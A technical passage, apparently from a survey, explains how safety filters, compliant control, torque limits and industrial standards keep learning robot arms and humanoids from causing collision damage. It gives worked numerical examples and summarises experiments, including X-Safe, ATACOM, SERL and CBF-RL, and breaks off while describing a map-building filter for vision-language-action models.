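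If the sensor overestimates the distance by 0.15 m, it reports 0.65 m, so the filter calculates h = 0.55 m and allows 1.1 m/s. If the policy keeps commanding 1.2 m/s, the gripper touches the wall after about 1.2 s. The sensor then still reports 0.15 m, which is 5 cm outside the margin, so the filter still allows an approach at 0.1 m/s. The impact is slow, but the filter keeps letting the gripper push against the wall. To prevent contact, the margin has to be larger than the sensor's error.

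Delay can do more damage, even if the sensor is accurate. Suppose every reading is half a second old and a gripper starts from rest 0.5 m from a wall. The filter lets it move at 0.8 m/s for the first half-second, because it is still using the starting distance. The gripper covers 0.4 m, which leaves only the 0.1 m margin. The readings then begin to fall, but the gripper hits the wall about 0.15 s later at almost 0.6 m/s. With a delay of 0.1 s, it would have stayed outside the margin.

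The robot also holds each command until the next one arrives. At ten commands a second and α = 2, the gripper uses up at most a fifth of its remaining room per step. With α = 12, it could use up 120% and overshoot the margin. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires α times the duration of a step to be at most 1. Its proof also subtracts a small error for curved obstacles, and this error shrinks as the steps get shorter.

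### What if the robot cannot slow down in time?

The wall example assumes that the gripper changes speed instantly. If it can brake at only 2 m/s², and an engineer sets α = 5 so that it works faster, the filter allows 1.2 m/s until the gripper is 34 cm from the wall, since 5 × (0.34 − 0.1) = 1.2. The filter then limits it to lower speeds, but the gripper needs 36 cm to stop, so it hits the wall at almost 0.3 m/s even with a perfect sensor.

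Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, considers this a common gap between theory and practice. The theorem behind control barrier functions guarantees safety only if an allowed command exists everywhere in the safe region, given what the motors can really do. Kim calls a function that nobody has checked in this way a *candidate*, and warns that the theorem says nothing about candidates. A distance to the nearest obstacle is a typical one. For an arm with limited braking, a suitable condition must include the speed:

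speed² / (2 × braking) ≤ distance − margin

At 0.5 m from the wall, this allows up to 1.26 m/s, so the rule with α = 2 was stricter than necessary there. At 0.34 m, it allows only 0.98 m/s, so the rule with α = 5 was too lax.

Kim also questions what many demonstrations prove. If researchers model an arm as instantly reaching any commanded speed, standing still is always safe among stationary obstacles, and even a simple distance rule prevents collisions. This is a fair approximation for a slow arm with a stiff motor controller, such as the one that learned beside the cake. But success on such an arm is weak evidence that a method will work on a fast arm carrying a heavy load, or on a drone. Standing still is not safe among moving obstacles, so a guarantee there also needs a limit on how fast the obstacles can move.

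A robot may still be able to avoid a crash when no command satisfies the rule. Suppose the gripper is moving at 1.2 m/s when the filter with α = 2 takes over, 0.5 m from the wall. The filter requires an immediate drop to 0.8 m/s, but the motors cannot slow the gripper that quickly. Full braking would still stop it 14 cm from the wall, outside the margin. If the filter took over at 30 cm instead, no command could prevent the collision. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) separates such cases into "representational" infeasibility, which comes from how the engineer has described the safe region, and "intrinsic" infeasibility. It warns that neither the value of h nor the existence of an allowed command measures how safe a robot is. A filter that stops intervening when its program has no solution may therefore miss the last chance to brake.

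### An action space that contains only safe motions

Engineers can also change what the policy's outputs do, so that every possible output produces a safe motion. *ATACOM*, short for Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold, works this way. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, write each limit as k(s) ≤ 0 and add a *slack variable* μ, which measures the room that is left:

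k(s) + μ = 0

For the wall, μ is the distance minus the margin. All combinations of state and slack that satisfy the equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. The policy's output is a direction and speed along this surface. Moving towards the wall uses up slack at the same rate, and the method makes slack harder to use up as it runs out. In the simplest version with one dimension, the result is

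speed towards the wall = output × βμ / √(1 + (βμ)²)

where β sets how late the slowing begins. With β = 5 per metre and an output of 1 m/s, the gripper moves at 0.89 m/s when it has 40 cm of room, 0.45 m/s at 10 cm and 0.10 m/s at 2 cm. A random output is therefore as safe as a trained one. Movements away from the wall slow down too, which is the drawback that Magliano and colleagues later removed.

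With a larger β, the robot keeps its full speed for longer but needs more frequent commands, because the permitted speed changes more abruptly near the wall. In a simple simulation with one stationary obstacle, the robot never collided during training at any setting, but at the most cautious setting it was too slow to reach its target in time.

The method needs a formula for the distance to each obstacle. For complicated shapes such as a person or a shelf, *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) uses neural networks trained to estimate this distance, but their estimates can be wrong.

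Moving obstacles are harder to handle because the filter must also compensate for their motion. Liu and colleagues tested a filter in a flat simulated world, where a simple hand-written controller steered a robot among ten circling obstacles. The table gives the share of 1,000 episodes in which the robot reached its target within the time limit and without a collision.

| Obstacles' top speed, relative to the robot's | Exact velocities known | Velocities estimated from noisy positions | Obstacles treated as stationary |
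|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| 100% | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| 150% | 87% | 58% | 24% |

Even exact information was not enough when obstacles were as fast as the robot, because several could close in at once and leave no safe way out.

### Air hockey on a real arm

Liu and colleagues also trained a real KUKA arm to shoot an air-hockey puck into a goal. The arm had to obey 21 limits, including not driving its mallet into the table or its edges and not lowering its elbow or wrist too far.

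The policy was trained in simulation, where it scored in 87% of attempts. On the real table it scored in only 12%, because the puck and the arm moved slightly differently. The arm then practised for 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back after each shot. The success rate fell at first, because the critic from the simulation was inaccurate for the real table, and then rose to 71%, compared with 30% for a conventional planner.

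This is the strongest evidence that a filter lets a fast real robot improve through its own trial and error. Every 500 episodes, Liu and colleagues ran 100 test episodes, and the largest violation in these tests was close to zero. They do not give a separate count for the training episodes, in which the policy acted more randomly. Training from scratch would have taken more than 100 hours, so they began training with the filter using a policy that could already hit the puck.

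In simulation, when the filter's model was correct, the arm broke a limit in 0.1% of training episodes, mainly because it received only 50 commands a second and did not follow them perfectly. Violations became more frequent when the model overestimated the arm's top speed, because the filter relied on movements that the motors could not carry out. Underestimating the speed generally led to fewer violations but slower shots.

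Liu and colleagues proved that limited errors lead to limited violations. If disturbances change the distance to the wall by at most ω metres per second, and the filter corrects violations at a rate of λ per second, then

largest lasting violation ≤ ω / λ

With ω = 0.05 m/s and λ = 10 per second, the arm can end up 5 mm inside its margin. A 1 cm margin would therefore prevent contact if the motors can deliver the correction.

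### A safe region built from random samples

Control barrier functions and ATACOM both need an engineer to write suitable formulas for the robot and its surroundings. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, need only a *collision checker*, a program that tests whether the robot would touch anything in a given set of joint angles. Most robot simulators include one. Before each movement, X-Safe builds a small safe region around the current joint angles:

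1. Draw 1,024 random sets of joint angles near the current one, and add some close to the planned movement.
2. Test all of them for collisions.
3. If a statistical test finds few enough collisions, accept the region.
4. Otherwise, cut off the parts with collisions using flat planes, and go back to step 1, up to 12 times.

The filter then shortens the policy's movement without changing its direction. Suppose the longest permitted movement in this direction is 0.03 radians and the safe region ends after 0.012. The filter multiplies every movement by 0.012 / 0.03 = 0.4, so a movement of 0.02 becomes 0.008. It also shortens movements that would have stayed inside the region, such as 0.01, which becomes 0.004, so the arm slows down before it gets close to an obstacle.

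With the team's settings, the guarantee is that there is at most a 0.5% chance that more than 2% of an accepted region is in collision. For a sequence of eight movements, the chance that at least one region exceeds that 2% limit is at most 4%. To turn this into a limit on the probability that the robot's actual movement will end in a collision, Beaudin and colleagues assume that movements are spread evenly over the region. But a policy heading for the box may end up in the part that is in collision more often than chance, a risk that the extra samples near the planned movement reduce. The guarantee also applies only to *quasi-static* surroundings, where objects may change position occasionally but do not move while the arm passes them.

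The team tested X-Safe on two robot arms running policies trained to imitate demonstrations. In simulation, a Franka arm picked up a can among other objects, and the team compared X-Safe with methods including RAIL, an earlier filter that calculates which positions a simplified model of the arm can reach. On hardware, an xArm7 carried an object to a bin past a cylinder that was absent during training.

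| Arm | Filter | Task completed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka, simulated | None | 73% | 31% of steps |
| Franka, simulated | RAIL | 53% | 0.8% of steps |
| Franka, simulated | X-Safe | 66% | 0.04% of steps |
| xArm7, real | None | 52% | 100% of runs |
| xArm7, real | X-Safe | 44% | 0% of runs |

The real arm made 25 runs in each condition. With X-Safe, its true collision rate could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence, but the improvement over a collision in every run is far too large to be chance. The drop in completed tasks, from 13 runs to 11, could easily be chance. The simulated arm was in contact for 0.04% of steps, which makes contact look rarer than it was. Episodes averaged about 1,060 steps, so this is roughly one step in contact for every two or three episodes.

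The filter's main drawback was that the arm took longer to finish. Successful real runs took 97 s on average, compared with 54 s without the filter. If X-Safe finds no acceptable region in time, it moves the arm to the middle of the best region found so far, away from the obstacles. In simulation, stopping the arm instead cut the success rate from 66% to 44%, because the arm got stuck. But moving away can also lead to an endless loop. This caused the remaining failures on the real arm, where the filter kept pushing the arm back from the cylinder and the policy kept steering it forward again.

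In another 20 real runs, the team estimated the cylinder's position with a camera and treated the cylinder as 2 mm larger to allow for errors in that estimate. There were no collisions. People also tried to steer the real arm into obstacles by hand, and the filter moved it away.

### How does a filter change what the robot learns?

A filter can prevent the policy from learning that a command is bad. If the policy commands 0.9 m/s, 1.2 m/s or 3 m/s towards the wall, the barrier filter reduces all three to 0.8 m/s. All three then earn the same reward, so the policy can't learn from the data to prefer the slowest. Beaudin and colleagues cite earlier work in which filters that move commands to the edge of the safe region made learning unstable. Scaling, as in ATACOM and X-Safe, avoids mapping different commands to the same one.

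The learning program also has to record the right command. Pham and colleagues compared four ways of doing this in 7,000 simulated episodes of the reaching task and measured how long each took to reach the same average reward.

| Command the robot executes | What the policy learns from | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Proposed command | 5,350, with collisions |
| Corrected | Proposed command | 4,950 |
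| Corrected | Corrected command | Never reached it |
| Corrected | Both, with a penalty on unsafe proposals | 3,250 |

Learning only from corrected commands failed, probably because they differed too much from what the untrained policy would have done. Recovery RL needed the proposed command in its data for a similar reason. The most successful version trains first on the proposed command, with a penalty that grows with the size of the violation, and then on the corrected command with the full reward. The policy learns both that its proposal was bad and which command would have been better. This version needed about two hours less training than learning without a filter.

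Training with a filter also prepares the policy to work with one. When Kiemel and Kröger added their braking check to a humanoid policy trained without it, the check replaced 23% of the robot's movements, and the robot reached 14.9 targets per episode. With a policy trained with the check, 9% of movements were replaced and the robot reached 16.1 targets. Without any protection, it reached 18.6 targets but collided in most episodes. X-Safe's endless loops are consistent with this, since its policies had never trained with the filter.

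A policy that has always had a filter may depend on it completely. Yang and colleagues showed this in a simulated flat world where a robot must reach a goal among obstacles. They trained policies with a barrier filter, with an extra reward term, with both or with neither, and tested each policy in about 1,000 new environments.

| Used in training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
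|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | – | 91.9% |
| Both | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained only with the filter had never been trained on the outcomes of the commands the filter blocked, and when the filter was removed, it did worse than a policy trained without any protection.

The reward term tells the policy when the filter had to step in. Its size is

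min(allowed approach speed − proposed approach speed, 0) + exp(−(size of the correction)² / σ²) − 1

If the policy commands 1.2 m/s where 0.8 m/s is allowed, and σ = 0.5, the first part of the penalty is −0.4 and the rest is −0.47. A command that needs no correction gets zero. The penalty trains the policy to propose safe commands by itself.

When tested without the filter, the policy trained with both the filter and the reward term did hardly better than the policy trained with the reward term alone, so nearly all of the lasting improvement came from the reward term. The filter prevented violations during training and made training faster. It also seems to have made the policy more robust. When the simulation randomly disturbed the robot's motion, the policy trained with both succeeded in 91.7% of tests without the filter, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with the reward term alone.

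Yang and colleagues then applied CBF-RL to a Unitree G1 humanoid. They wanted the robot to run without a filter because noisy estimates of its state make filters unreliable on hardware, and because a humanoid has little spare computing power. The real robot walked around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed straight at them, and it climbed stairs with steps up to 30 cm high. A robot running a policy trained without CBF-RL caught its feet on the high steps and stumbled.

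All of this training took place in the IsaacLab simulator, with 4,096 robots at once, so the filter prevented only simulated collisions. The experiment does not show that a humanoid can learn safely on hardware. The guarantee no longer holds if the filter is removed, and in the flat world the success rate was about six percentage points lower without it. Yang and colleagues give no collision rate for the real humanoid.

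### What does each guarantee assume?

All these filters work as intended only if their description of the robot and its surroundings is accurate enough. They differ most in what they do when no safe command exists.

| Filter | Robot and motors | Obstacles | Timing | If no safe command exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking check | Joints follow the simulated movement, and the motors can deliver the planned braking | Known shape and position, stationary | Check finishes within each 0.1 s step | Executes the last braking movement that passed the check |
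| OptLayer | Joints follow the commanded positions, with speed and torque limits included | Known distance, and known velocity if they move | Distances are up to date at every step | Program has no solution, so its output may break a limit |
| Control barrier function | Known equations of motion, and h checked against the real motor limits | Known distance, and a limit on their speed | Continuous control, or short enough steps | Filter is undefined, so engineers must add a backup |
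| ATACOM | Known equations of motion with limited errors, and motors able to carry out the result | Known distance and velocity | Frequent commands, 50 to 100 a second in the tests | Computes a compromise that comes as close as possible to the limits |
| X-Safe | Accurate shape of the arm, which moves to the commanded joint angles | Known shape and position, almost stationary | Sampling finishes before the next movement | Moves to the middle of the best region found, without a guarantee |

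The braking check's entry in the last column is the most convincing, because its backup is ready before the robot needs it. The check achieves this by excluding moving obstacles. For the other filters, engineers have to show separately that the robot will never reach a state where no command is safe. Liu and colleagues call showing this under real motor limits an open problem.

None of the five guarantees directly includes a delay between measuring an obstacle and reacting to it. An engineer can allow for one by enlarging the margin:

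margin ≥ distance error + (robot's speed + obstacle's speed) × delay

With a distance error of 2 cm, a delay of 0.1 s and an arm moving at 0.8 m/s, the margin must be at least 10 cm. If the box can also move towards the arm at 0.5 m/s, the minimum margin rises to 15 cm. A gripper 10 cm wide then needs a gap of 40 cm between two such boxes. Large margins make a cluttered workbench impassable, so better sensors also give a robot more space to move in while it learns.

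The list of obstacles matters as much as the margin. If the box has moved but the list still has its old position, all of these filters let the arm drive into it. The list also has to leave out the cup because the gripper must touch it, so the collision limits do not stop the policy from knocking the cup over.

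## What limits the harm when a collision happens anyway?

When the arm hits the box despite its safety filter, the damage depends on the arm's speed and moving mass, the stiffness and shape of the colliding surfaces, and how hard the motors keep pushing afterwards. Engineers can limit all of these without knowing where the box is, so the limits still help when the sensors, the safety critic and the filter fail.

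### The physics of an impact

A moving arm carries kinetic energy:

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

Suppose the part of the arm that hits the box behaves like a 4 kg mass. At 1 m/s it carries 2 J, and at 0.5 m/s it carries 0.5 J, so halving the speed quarters the energy. The surfaces absorb this energy by bending, compressing or breaking. If the contact acts like a spring with stiffness k, and the box can't move because it stands against a wall, then

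peak force = speed × √(mass × k)

| Surface | Stiffness k | Peak force at 1 m/s | Peak force at 0.5 m/s | Compression at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40,000 N/m | 400 N | 200 N | 1 cm |
| Padded | 10,000 N/m | 200 N | 100 N | 2 cm |

Halving the arm's speed halves the peak force. Padding that makes the contact four times softer also halves it, but the padding has to compress twice as far, so a thin layer of foam doesn't help much against a fast arm.

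The mass in the formula differs from the arm's actual mass. Parts near the base may add little because they hardly move while the gripper swings, but the motors add more than their own mass. With a gear ratio of 100, a motor turns 100 times as fast as its joint, and its rotor resists a sudden stop 10,000 times as strongly as it would if it sat directly on the joint. The object's mass also matters. If the arm hits a 0.5 kg box that is free to slide, the box gets pushed away and the peak force on the hard surface drops from 400 N to about 130 N. The force does not drop this way for a hand caught between the arm and a wall, because the hand cannot move away.

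The contact area determines how concentrated the force is. A force of 100 N on a flat pad of 1,000 mm² may leave no mark, while the same force on a corner of 10 mm² produces 100 times the pressure. Rounded edges therefore reduce injuries even if the force stays the same.

These formulas describe only the first moments of contact. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues distinguish these impact peaks from the sustained force that follows if the robot keeps pushing. A stiff position controller with a target 5 cm inside the box pushes harder and harder until the box gives way or the motors reach their limit. On the hard surface, the force peaks about 16 ms after first contact, long before a policy that gives ten commands a second can react, so a faster controller has to limit the force.

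### An arm that yields like a spring

*Impedance control* makes the motors imitate a spring and a damper between the gripper and its target position:

force = stiffness × gap + damping × rate at which the gap changes

With a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the spring part pulls the gripper toward its target with 20 N when the two are 2 cm apart. If the gripper meets an obstacle, it stops and presses with that force, and someone can push the gripper aside by hand.

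A random command can still make the gap large. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, a software package for reinforcement learning on real arms, describe a policy that sets a new target ten times a second, while an impedance controller computes the force 1,000 times a second. If the policy puts the target 10 cm inside the tabletop, a stiffness of 1,000 N/m produces 100 N. Their controller therefore moves the target back whenever it is more than a distance Δ from the gripper's real position. This is called *reference limiting*, and it gives

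largest steady force = stiffness × Δ

With 1,000 N/m and a Δ of 1 cm, the spring never pushes with more than 10 N, wherever the policy puts the target.

The damper adds a force while the gap is changing. The paper's upper limit for this force is 2 × damping × Δ × control frequency. With a damping of 50 N·s/m, that comes to 1,000 N, a hundred times the spring's share. But to reach it, the gap would have to swing from one extreme to the other within a millisecond, at a speed of 20 m/s. At a more realistic 0.5 m/s, the damper contributes 25 N. So the limit on the steady force is useful, but the limit on the total force is too loose to guarantee much. Neither limit covers the energy the arm already carries when it hits something.

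Engineers could instead make the policy's commands smaller, but this would slow down learning. Delicate parts such as circuit boards may need a very small Δ. If Δ is 0.1 mm and each command can move the target by at most Δ, the arm needs 100 seconds to approach a socket 10 cm away. The fast controller applies the same limit 100 times per command, so in free space the target can advance by up to 1 cm per command and the approach takes about one second. When contact stops the gripper, the target stays within 0.1 mm of it. Luo and colleagues also considered lowering the stiffness, which makes the arm less accurate, and using a force sensor, which can be noisy and hard to calibrate.

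Luo and colleagues checked the controller by commanding a real Franka arm to keep moving down after it reached a table. The controller held the target back, and it did not alter a fast movement through free space. The arm then learned three tasks with 20 demonstrations each. It took 20 minutes to learn to insert a component into a circuit board, 31 minutes to learn to route a cable, and 105 minutes to learn to move an object between two bins and back. Each policy succeeded in all 100 tests. Researchers at another university set up the software in under three hours and needed 19 minutes to teach their own arm to insert a peg. Luo and colleagues call the limit crucial, but they report no contact forces and no training runs without it, so the experiments don't show how much damage it prevented.

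HIL-SERL, the system with an operator beside the robot, uses the same controller for most of its tasks so that the policy can try random actions while it learns. For two fast movements, whipping a block out of a tower and flipping an object in a pan, Luo and colleagues let the policy command forces directly, without the spring and its limit.

### Raising the torque limit step by step

Another approach is to start with weak motors and allow more torque as the policy gets safer. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, assume that damage occurs only when the robot breaks a safety rule and that the worst possible damage is proportional to the torque limit. This gives

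expected damage ≤ share of steps that break the rule × torque limit

The engineer sets a budget for the expected damage, and training works like this:

1. Start with a torque limit so low that the damage stays within the budget even if every step breaks the rule.
2. Run the policy for a few episodes, measure the share of steps that break the rule, and update the policy.
3. Predict how high this share could be in the next round.
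4. Set the torque limit to the budget divided by the predicted share, and go back to step 2.

The prediction in step 3 is deliberately pessimistic. The program counts every command that the old torque limit cut off but the higher one allows as possibly unsafe, along with every change in the policy's choices. The learning algorithm restricts each update to a KL divergence of 0.05, at which two bell curves with the same standard deviation differ in about 12.5% of their area.

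Suppose the budget is 0.5, 20% of steps break the rule, and 5% of the torques exceed the old limit. The predicted share is 20% + 5% + 12.5% = 37.5%, so the new limit is 1.3 N·m. Once both measured shares have fallen to 2%, the limit can rise to 3 N·m. It can fall again if the policy gets worse.

Held and colleagues tested the method on a PR2 robot that had first trained in a simulator to swirl a cup in a circle without tilting it. In a second simulator, where the robot's parts were much lighter and less damped, the full method kept the average damage estimate within the budget, but the estimate exceeded the budget when they left out either part of the prediction. The real robot stayed within its budget in all three training runs. In a separate test with a cup full of almonds, it spilled an average of 7.8 almonds in about eight minutes, while a robot without torque limits spilled 18.2.

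The real robot had so much friction that the team had to start at 1.8 N·m, above the budget of 1.3 N·m. Step 1 therefore no longer held, and the robot would have exceeded the budget if more than 72% of the first steps had broken the rule. The budget is also only an average, so it permits a rare but serious accident.

Torque is an incomplete measure of harm when an arm is near a box. A force of 5 N over 40 cm gives the arm 2 J of energy, as much as 20 N over 10 cm, so even a weak arm can reach a dangerous speed if it has enough room. A low torque limit also weakens braking. With half the braking torque, the arm needs twice the distance to stop, unless friction or a mechanical brake helps. Held and colleagues note that a speed limit could replace the torque limit, and for collisions with a box it would often be the better choice.

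### Letting the policy choose the stiffness

An arm needs to be stiff to push something heavy aside and soft when it brushes against a wall, so no single stiffness suits the whole task. *SRL-VIC* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2024) therefore let the policy set the stiffness along with each movement. An arm without a camera had to guide a 3 cm wide peg through a maze with 5 cm wide channels, partly blocked by loose obstacles. The policy could choose any stiffness from 300 to 1,000 N/m and move the target position up to 3 cm along each axis, which limited the steady spring force along one axis to 9 N at the softest setting and 30 N at the stiffest.

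The system also has a safety critic and a backup policy, as in Recovery RL. Both receive only force and torque readings, so they can't memorise where the walls are. Zhang and colleagues pretrained them on about 40,000 simulated steps, 185 of which exceeded the force limit.

In simulated training, a fixed stiffness of 300 N/m led to the fewest violations, but the arm got stuck at the obstacles. Variable stiffness led to the next fewest violations, and the arm completed the task more often than with any other method. The trained policy made the arm stiffer in the direction of travel and softer sideways. It got the arm through the maze in all 100 simulated tests without exceeding the force limit. On a real arm, with piles of bolts as obstacles, the policy succeeded in four of five runs, and in all six runs after the team retrained it with noisy sensor readings. With only six runs, the retrained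 policy's true failure rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence.

Changing the stiffness can itself be risky because it can add energy that the arm turns into speed. With a 3 cm gap, for example, a jump from 300 to 1,000 N/m adds 0.3 J to the imitated spring. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes *energy tanks* as a safeguard. The controller tracks how much energy it may still add and stops adding energy when none is left, even if a delay or an incorrect setting would otherwise make the force grow.

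In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a UR3e arm to take small objects, such as screws, from a person's open palm. They set a limit of 50 N for the force of contact with the hand. In simulation, a policy rewarded only for reaching the object exceeded the limit in 52% of episodes. Adding a reward for gentle contact reduced this to 13%, and further rewards for smooth movement and for slowing down near the hand reduced it to 0.2%.

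On the real arm, a filter also capped the kinetic energy at 0.30 J. With the team's figure of 0.93 kg for the moving mass, that allows a top speed of 0.8 m/s. Halving the speed would cut the energy to a quarter, or 0.075 J. In 360 handovers with 12 people, the force always stayed below 10 N, and it stayed below 7 N in 95% of them.

Mulkana and colleagues present the energy cap as a guarantee that the force stays below 50 N. According to the spring formula, this is true only if the contact is softer than about 4,200 N/m, because the same energy produces a higher force on a harder surface. The moving mass of 0.93 kg also looks too low, since the gripper alone weighs roughly that much. The measurements are good evidence that these handovers were gentle, but they don't establish a force limit for a knuckle against a table edge.

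A learned force limit can also fail when conditions change, as *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, 2026) shows in simulation. The policy inserts a peg into a tilted hole while keeping the force along the hole below a limit, which varied from 6.5 to 9 N in training. It receives this limit as an input and requests a gain, which determines how strongly the controller corrects position errors. The controller guarantees that the gain stays within a permitted range, but the policy has to learn to respect the force limit. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded without exceeding the force limit.

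| Simulated condition | Learned policy | Fixed gain |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 85.8% | 50.1% |
| Hole's position and angle vary twice as much | 84.6% | 32.6% |
| Contact 25% stiffer | 32.5% | 0.7% |
| Friction above the training range | 14.9% | 0% |
| Several changes at once | 0% | 0% |

Under training conditions, the policy inserted the peg in 96.5% of attempts, but in about one attempt in nine it did so while exceeding the force limit. At the strictest limit in training, 6.5 N, it inserted the peg within the limit in 37% of attempts, compared with 3% for a policy that did not receive the limit as an input. At 5.5 N, outside the training range, it usually inserted the peg but always exceeded the limit. A team that needs a firm force limit on hardware should therefore put it in the fast controller, as in SERL, and use learning to reduce the force further.

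### Fences, emergency stops and safe distances

Factories have long protected people from robots with fences, and opening a fence's gate stops the robot inside. This suits learning because the policy can try anything without endangering anyone outside, but the fence doesn't protect the box, the gripper or the person who enters to reset the scene. The main international standard, ISO 10218, limits a robot to 0.25 m/s when someone controls it manually at close range. At that speed, the 4 kg mass from the earlier example has a sixteenth of the energy it has at 1 m/s.

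An emergency stop lets a person halt the robot with a button. Some stops cut the power immediately, while others brake the robot under control before cutting the power. The person has to notice the danger and reach the button, so the stop usually limits only what happens after the first impact.

ISO published a revised edition of ISO 10218 in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 the complete installation, including the rules for sharing a workspace with people that ISO had first published in 2016 as a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. In *speed and separation monitoring*, sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops before that distance gets too small:

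minimum distance = person's movement + robot's movement until it has stopped + allowance for sensor errors

People typically walk at about 1.6 m/s. At 1 m/s, the arm from the earlier braking example needs 0.6 s and 35 cm to stop, and in that time the person walks 96 cm. With 10 cm for sensor errors, the minimum distance is about 1.4 m. Halving the arm's speed reduces this distance to less than 80 cm.

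*Power and force limiting* allows contact but restricts how hard the robot may press on each part of a person's body. For a hand, ISO/TS 15066 allows 140 N in sustained contact and 280 N in a brief impact, and sets separate limits on pressure. The 50 N limit in ContactRL is stricter. These limits are meant to protect people, and a force acceptable for a hand can easily crush a paper cup.

All these safeguards can work with a policy that changes every few seconds, provided they run in a separate safety controller that the learning program can't alter. The safety assessment has to cover the fastest and most awkward movement that the controller permits, not just the current policy's movements, because any update could produce it. The assessment also has to include the tool, since the same arm is much more dangerous with a knife than with a foam gripper.

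The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires an independent assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. This could apply to a learned safety critic that is a person's only protection. A task policy behind a fixed speed limit raises fewer questions, because the limit stays the same whatever the policy learns.

### When cutting the power makes things worse

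An arm bolted to a table can lock its brakes and stay where it is, but a humanoid robot needs its motors to balance, so cutting the power makes it fall. A fall that lowers a 60 kg humanoid's centre of mass by 70 cm releases about 410 J, roughly 200 times the energy of the arm at 1 m/s. A child or pet beside the robot could therefore be safer if the robot kept moving.

A better emergency stop for a walking robot would make the robot crouch or sit before cutting power. This requires a working battery and motors, and a controller that can keep the robot balanced as it lowers itself. If that controller is a learned policy, the emergency stop depends on the component it is meant to guard against. Speed and separation monitoring has a similar problem, because the robot may need another step before it can stand still, and the minimum distance has to include the area where it could fall.

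ISO has been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reported in October that humanoids could start working outside fences within 18 months, but that the safety standards for this were far from ready. He names Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and 1X among the companies with large advance orders. Until a standard exists, each company has to make its own case that its robot stops safely, and customers have no common test for comparing robots.

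### What a soft, slow robot cannot do

A softer arm is less accurate. If a half-kilogram cup hangs from a gripper with a vertical stiffness of 300 N/m, and the controller doesn't compensate for the weight, the gripper sags by 1.6 cm. At 1,000 N/m it sags by 0.5 cm. An arm soft enough to hit the box gently may therefore hit it more often, because the sagging cup no longer clears the top. In ContactRL, the energy cap also suppressed small corrections near the target. Only half of 30 test movements ended within 1 cm of the target, and some participants moved their hands to help the robot.

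Gentle limits also make training longer. In the maze, simulated training took an average of 68 hours with a fixed stiffness of 300 N/m and 14 hours with variable stiffness, partly because episodes ran to full length when the arm got stuck. Held and colleagues let the torque limit rise by at most 5% per round. At that rate, going from 0.1 to 3 N·m takes 70 rounds, or almost an hour of robot motion, even if the policy is safe from the start.

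Some tasks can't be done under low speed or force limits, even with extra time. A robot has to move fast to whip a block out of a tower, and a spring limited to 10 N can't press a connector into a socket that needs 40 N. Engineers then have to raise the limit for that part of the task, which is often where a mistake does the most damage.

Small impacts also cause wear. In the ring-fitting task of Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues, a real arm exceeded its force limit about 160 times an hour. At that rate, a gearbox that could survive 100,000 such impacts would last about 630 hours, less than four weeks of continuous training. Lower forces make parts last longer. For example, a ball bearing lasts about eight times as long under half the load. A worn gearbox has more free play, so the arm becomes less accurate while it is still learning, and a policy that used to clear the box may start to touch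 it.

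## What remains unsafe when robots learn on real hardware?

The safety filters with the strongest guarantees need the position and shape of every obstacle. An engineer can measure and enter these for a laboratory bench, but in a kitchen the robot and its filter have to get them from cameras. Many teams now start from vision-language-action (VLA) models, which act directly on camera images and keep no list of obstacles.

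### Copying demonstrations gives no rule against contact

A VLA model usually begins as a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text to connect words with what a picture shows. Engineers then train it on recorded robot demonstrations and fine-tune it for a specific task. For *PhAIL*, a benchmark on a real Franka arm, Arkhangelskiy (2026) fine-tuned four such models on the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours of robot operation. The finished model outputs a *chunk* of commands, often covering half a second or more, and the robot executes part of it before the model processes new images.

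In its simplest form, this training minimises

average of (distance between predicted command and demonstrated command)²

When a policy learns from demonstrations, its training error does not account for contact. Suppose the demonstrator guided the gripper past a box on its left with 1 cm to spare. If the policy predicts a position 1.5 cm too far to the left, the gripper hits the box, but the error is the same as for a prediction 1.5 cm too far to the right, which misses it. The policy can also match the demonstrations without learning that the box was the reason for the detour.

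Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested what a policy learns from safe demonstrations on a real Franka arm. They fine-tuned two vision-language-action (VLA) models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on 200 demonstrations for each of two tasks, putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer. Obstacles were visible in the demonstrations but never blocked the path. When the team placed the same kinds of obstacle across the path, the arm hit them in all 80 runs. It still finished the task in 30% to 70% of runs, depending on the task and model, so the success rate alone would not have shown the collisions.

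Training on safe demonstrations prevents only some safety violations. In the simulated tests of *CarryOn* (2026), the original π0.5 policy broke a safety rule in 71.1% of episodes, and a π0.5 policy fine-tuned on safe demonstrations broke one in 52.6%. Adding a geometric safety filter to the original policy reduced violations to 22.7%, but the robot then completed its task without a violation in only 14.6% of episodes.

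### A filter that builds its own map

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, describe a filter for VLA models that needs no prepared list of obstacles and no retraining. It works in four steps:

1. Combine distance readings from several sensors into a three-dimensional grid, and mark the occupied cells. Leave out the arm itself and the objects it has to touch.
2. Compute a function h that is zero on the surface of every obstacle and positive in free space.
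3. Cover the arm, and anything it is holding, with sample points.
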